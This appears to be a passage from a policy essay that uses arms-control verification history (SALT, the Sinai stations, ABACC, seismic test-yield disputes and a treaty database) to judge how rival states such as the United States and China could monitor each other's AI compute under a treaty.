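In 1973 American satellites spotted unfamiliar new silos at Soviet missile fields. The silos would have broken the agreement if they were for missiles, but the Soviet Union said they were for launch control. By 1977 American analysts had seen enough evidence to agree. The Soviet Union complained that large shelters over American Minuteman silos hid the work underneath. The United States said the shelters kept the weather off fresh concrete, but eventually reduced their size by about half. The United States also objected to the Soviet use of an air-defence radar during missile tests, and the Soviet Union soon stopped using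 it that way.

This is the closest precedent for the investigation procedure that Cankaya's design still lacks. Its drawback became obvious after 1983, when American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was deep inland. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking spacecraft. The two sides argued for six years, until the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar was a violation and agreed to take it down. The United States had detected the violation with its own satellites and was free to respond as it liked, but it chose to stay in the treaty and keep objecting.

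### Two stations in the Sinai

Egypt and Israel had fought four wars by the time they signed a limited agreement in September 1975. Israel agreed to withdraw from two mountain passes in the western Sinai through which either army could attack the other. Neither country would rely on the other, or on the United Nations alone, to warn it of an attack.

The agreement let Israel keep its surveillance station near the passes and gave Egypt a new one. Each station could have up to 250 staff, who could only watch and listen. American civilians checked the people and equipment going into both stations and ran three smaller watch posts in the passes. They had to report any movement of troops into the passes to both governments and the United Nations. American aircraft also photographed the area regularly, and both sides received the results.

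Each country read its own instruments and could act on the readings without the other's approval. The Americans judged only simple things, such as whether a station was sticking to surveillance and whether a column of vehicles had entered a pass. They reported dozens of violations, mostly minor, and no fighting followed. The Americans would leave if both countries asked them to, but neither could dismiss them alone. The mission ended in 1980, after the two countries signed a peace treaty.

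The Americans were not neutral in Khrushchev's sense or any other. They armed Israel, and at Camp David they were reading Egypt's messages. Egypt could tolerate such a monitor more easily because it had its own station and wanted American help in recovering the rest of the Sinai. The United States and China have no patron of that kind, so any third party between them would have far less to offer and much less influence if either obstructed it.

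### Inspectors who cross the border

Argentina and Brazil are harder to fit into either arrangement. In the 1970s and 1980s both had military governments and uranium enrichment programmes closed to international inspectors, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. After civilians returned to power, the two presidents began visiting each other's secret plants. In 1991 the countries created a joint agency, ABACC, to account for all their nuclear material.

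ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. A commission with two members from each country oversees the agency and could in principle split two against two, as in Korea. In more than thirty years, the two countries have had no public deadlock of that sort.

In Korea, every inspection team included officers nominated by the accused side, who could stop the team from agreeing on a report. ABACC requires inspectors to come from the other country, so the host's nationals have no part in writing the findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has also inspected both Argentina and Brazil since 1994 and draws its own conclusions, which neither country can veto.

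The more important difference is probably political. By 1991 neither government wanted a bomb enough to pay for an arms race, and each mainly needed to show the other that it had stopped. ABACC is good evidence that a joint body can work between former rivals, but it started after the rivalry had cooled and has never had to rule on a serious accusation that one of its two members was determined to deny.

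### What a count of treaties shows

Researchers at Uppsala University have compiled a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses it to compare who carries out inspections. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties among many states, inspectors from an institution carried out inspections 47.4 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate for such inspectors in bilateral treaties.

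Much of the difference comes from the number of inspection arrangements required. If every member of a treaty inspects every other, n states need n(n − 1) arrangements. Two states need two, but the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would need 37,056.

The database's ten clauses forbidding interference with national technical means and its seven bans on concealment are all in bilateral treaties. Institutions, however, used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The IAEA, for example, keeps cameras and seals at nuclear plants all year round.

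Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a global AI treaty should have its own inspectorate. In their view, a neutral secretariat solves the coordination problem, and governments find it harder to dismiss its findings as political. The inspectorate would rely mainly on a worldwide network that gathers data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and would send inspectors when something looked wrong. They also want states to agree not to obstruct each other's national technical means, which would be new in a treaty among many states.

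Andersson Sundén and colleagues' most useful suggestion for rivals is to have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. A treaty may give members the right to demand a surprise inspection, but they tend not to use it when a great power protects the suspect. With an automatic trigger, the governments would still have to agree on the program that decides what counts as unusual, so two rivals would again face the original problem of who writes it.

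They also acknowledge that qualified inspectors could be hard to recruit, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The procedures would need constant revision too, because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons have.

The percentages show what states chose but not how well it worked, because the database counts a mechanism whether it caught cheats, missed them or was never used. The database also omits failed proposals, such as Khrushchev's council, and starts six years after the Korean armistice. Washington and Moscow signed many of the best-known bilateral treaties, so the 95 per cent may partly reflect the habits of one pair of countries. That pair resembles the United States and China more than most pairs do, so the figure is a reasonable guide to what Washington and Beijing might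 accept, though not to whether accepting it would be wise.

### Separate evidence or joint verdicts

| Arrangement | Who gathered the evidence | Who judged it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Commission, 1953–56 | Mixed teams, half from each side's nominees | The Commission, then officers from both sides | Tied votes, and an end to inspections after three years |
| Test-ban council, 1961 | International inspectors under the council | Three members, all of whom had to agree | The West rejected it |
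| ABM Treaty and SALT, 1972 | Each side's own satellites and other instruments | Each government, after private talks | Several disputes settled, and one open for six years |
| Sinai, 1975–80 | Each side's own station, with American watch posts | Each government | Mostly minor violations, then a peace treaty |
| ABACC, since 1991 | Each country's inspectors in the other, plus the IAEA | A joint commission, with separate IAEA conclusions | No public breakdown |

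The record supports letting each side gather its own evidence, but less strongly than the table suggests. SALT and the Sinai agreement covered things that are easy to see, such as silos and columns of tanks, and the governments that signed them wanted them to last. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of the arrangement from that of those two advantages.

Korea shows how much the outcome depends on whether a party wants the agreement. The UN Command knew from its own intelligence, without the Commission, that North Korea was rearming. It lacked a shared finding that would justify a response, but it eventually responded anyway by abandoning the limits. Better evidence of its own would probably have led it to do so sooner. After the discovery at Krasnoyarsk, the United States also had evidence and no shared finding, but it still valued the treaty.

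Separate monitors can also be wrong. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, and each estimated the size of the other's explosions from distant seismometers. During the 1980s the American government said that several Soviet tests had probably broken the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, because shock waves travel more efficiently through the old, hard rock under the main Soviet test site than through the rock under Nevada, where the Americans had calibrated their method. This made the Soviet explosions seem larger than they were.

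The size of such a mistake is easy to calculate. Suppose that the magnitude m of the seismic signal depends on the yield Y, in kilotons, as

m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where a depends on the rock. If analysts use a value of a that is too low by 0.2, they will overestimate every yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 280. More American seismometers of the same kind, using the same value of a, would all have confirmed the false alarm.

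The two countries reduced the problem by working together. In 1988 American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet test site from close by, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada, so each side could correct its own method. They cooperated only on the instruments, so neither side gained a veto over the other's conclusions. Daley gives a similar example, the Group of Scientific Experts, in which scientists from many countries spent two decades testing methods that later went into the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

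Rivals could copy this practice fairly directly. If they test their monitoring systems together before signing, they should include training runs whose true size both sides know, to expose errors like the one about the rock.

Satellite monitoring will be harder to copy for AI. American satellites photographed missile silos from outside, so the Soviet Union did not have to let an American instrument near its secrets. Satellites can be used to find a large data centre and estimate its power supply, but they can't show what its chips are computing. An instrument that shows this may also reveal how the owner builds its models. Daley argues that AI monitoring therefore has to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, in a way that the inspected state can check for itself.

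Cankaya's sealed room is an attempt to do this, but it is more like the Korean Commission than SALT, because nothing leaves the room unless the machines of states A and B agree. A dissenting officer in Korea could at least submit a report as "information only", which A's machine can't do.

The states could rely less on that room. A can count B's data centres, estimate their electricity use and track chip shipments without B's consent, and a treaty could protect those methods with the same two promises the superpowers made in 1972. If the machines in the room then disagreed, A could still compare the power a data centre was drawing with the work B had declared, and B could not veto the comparison.
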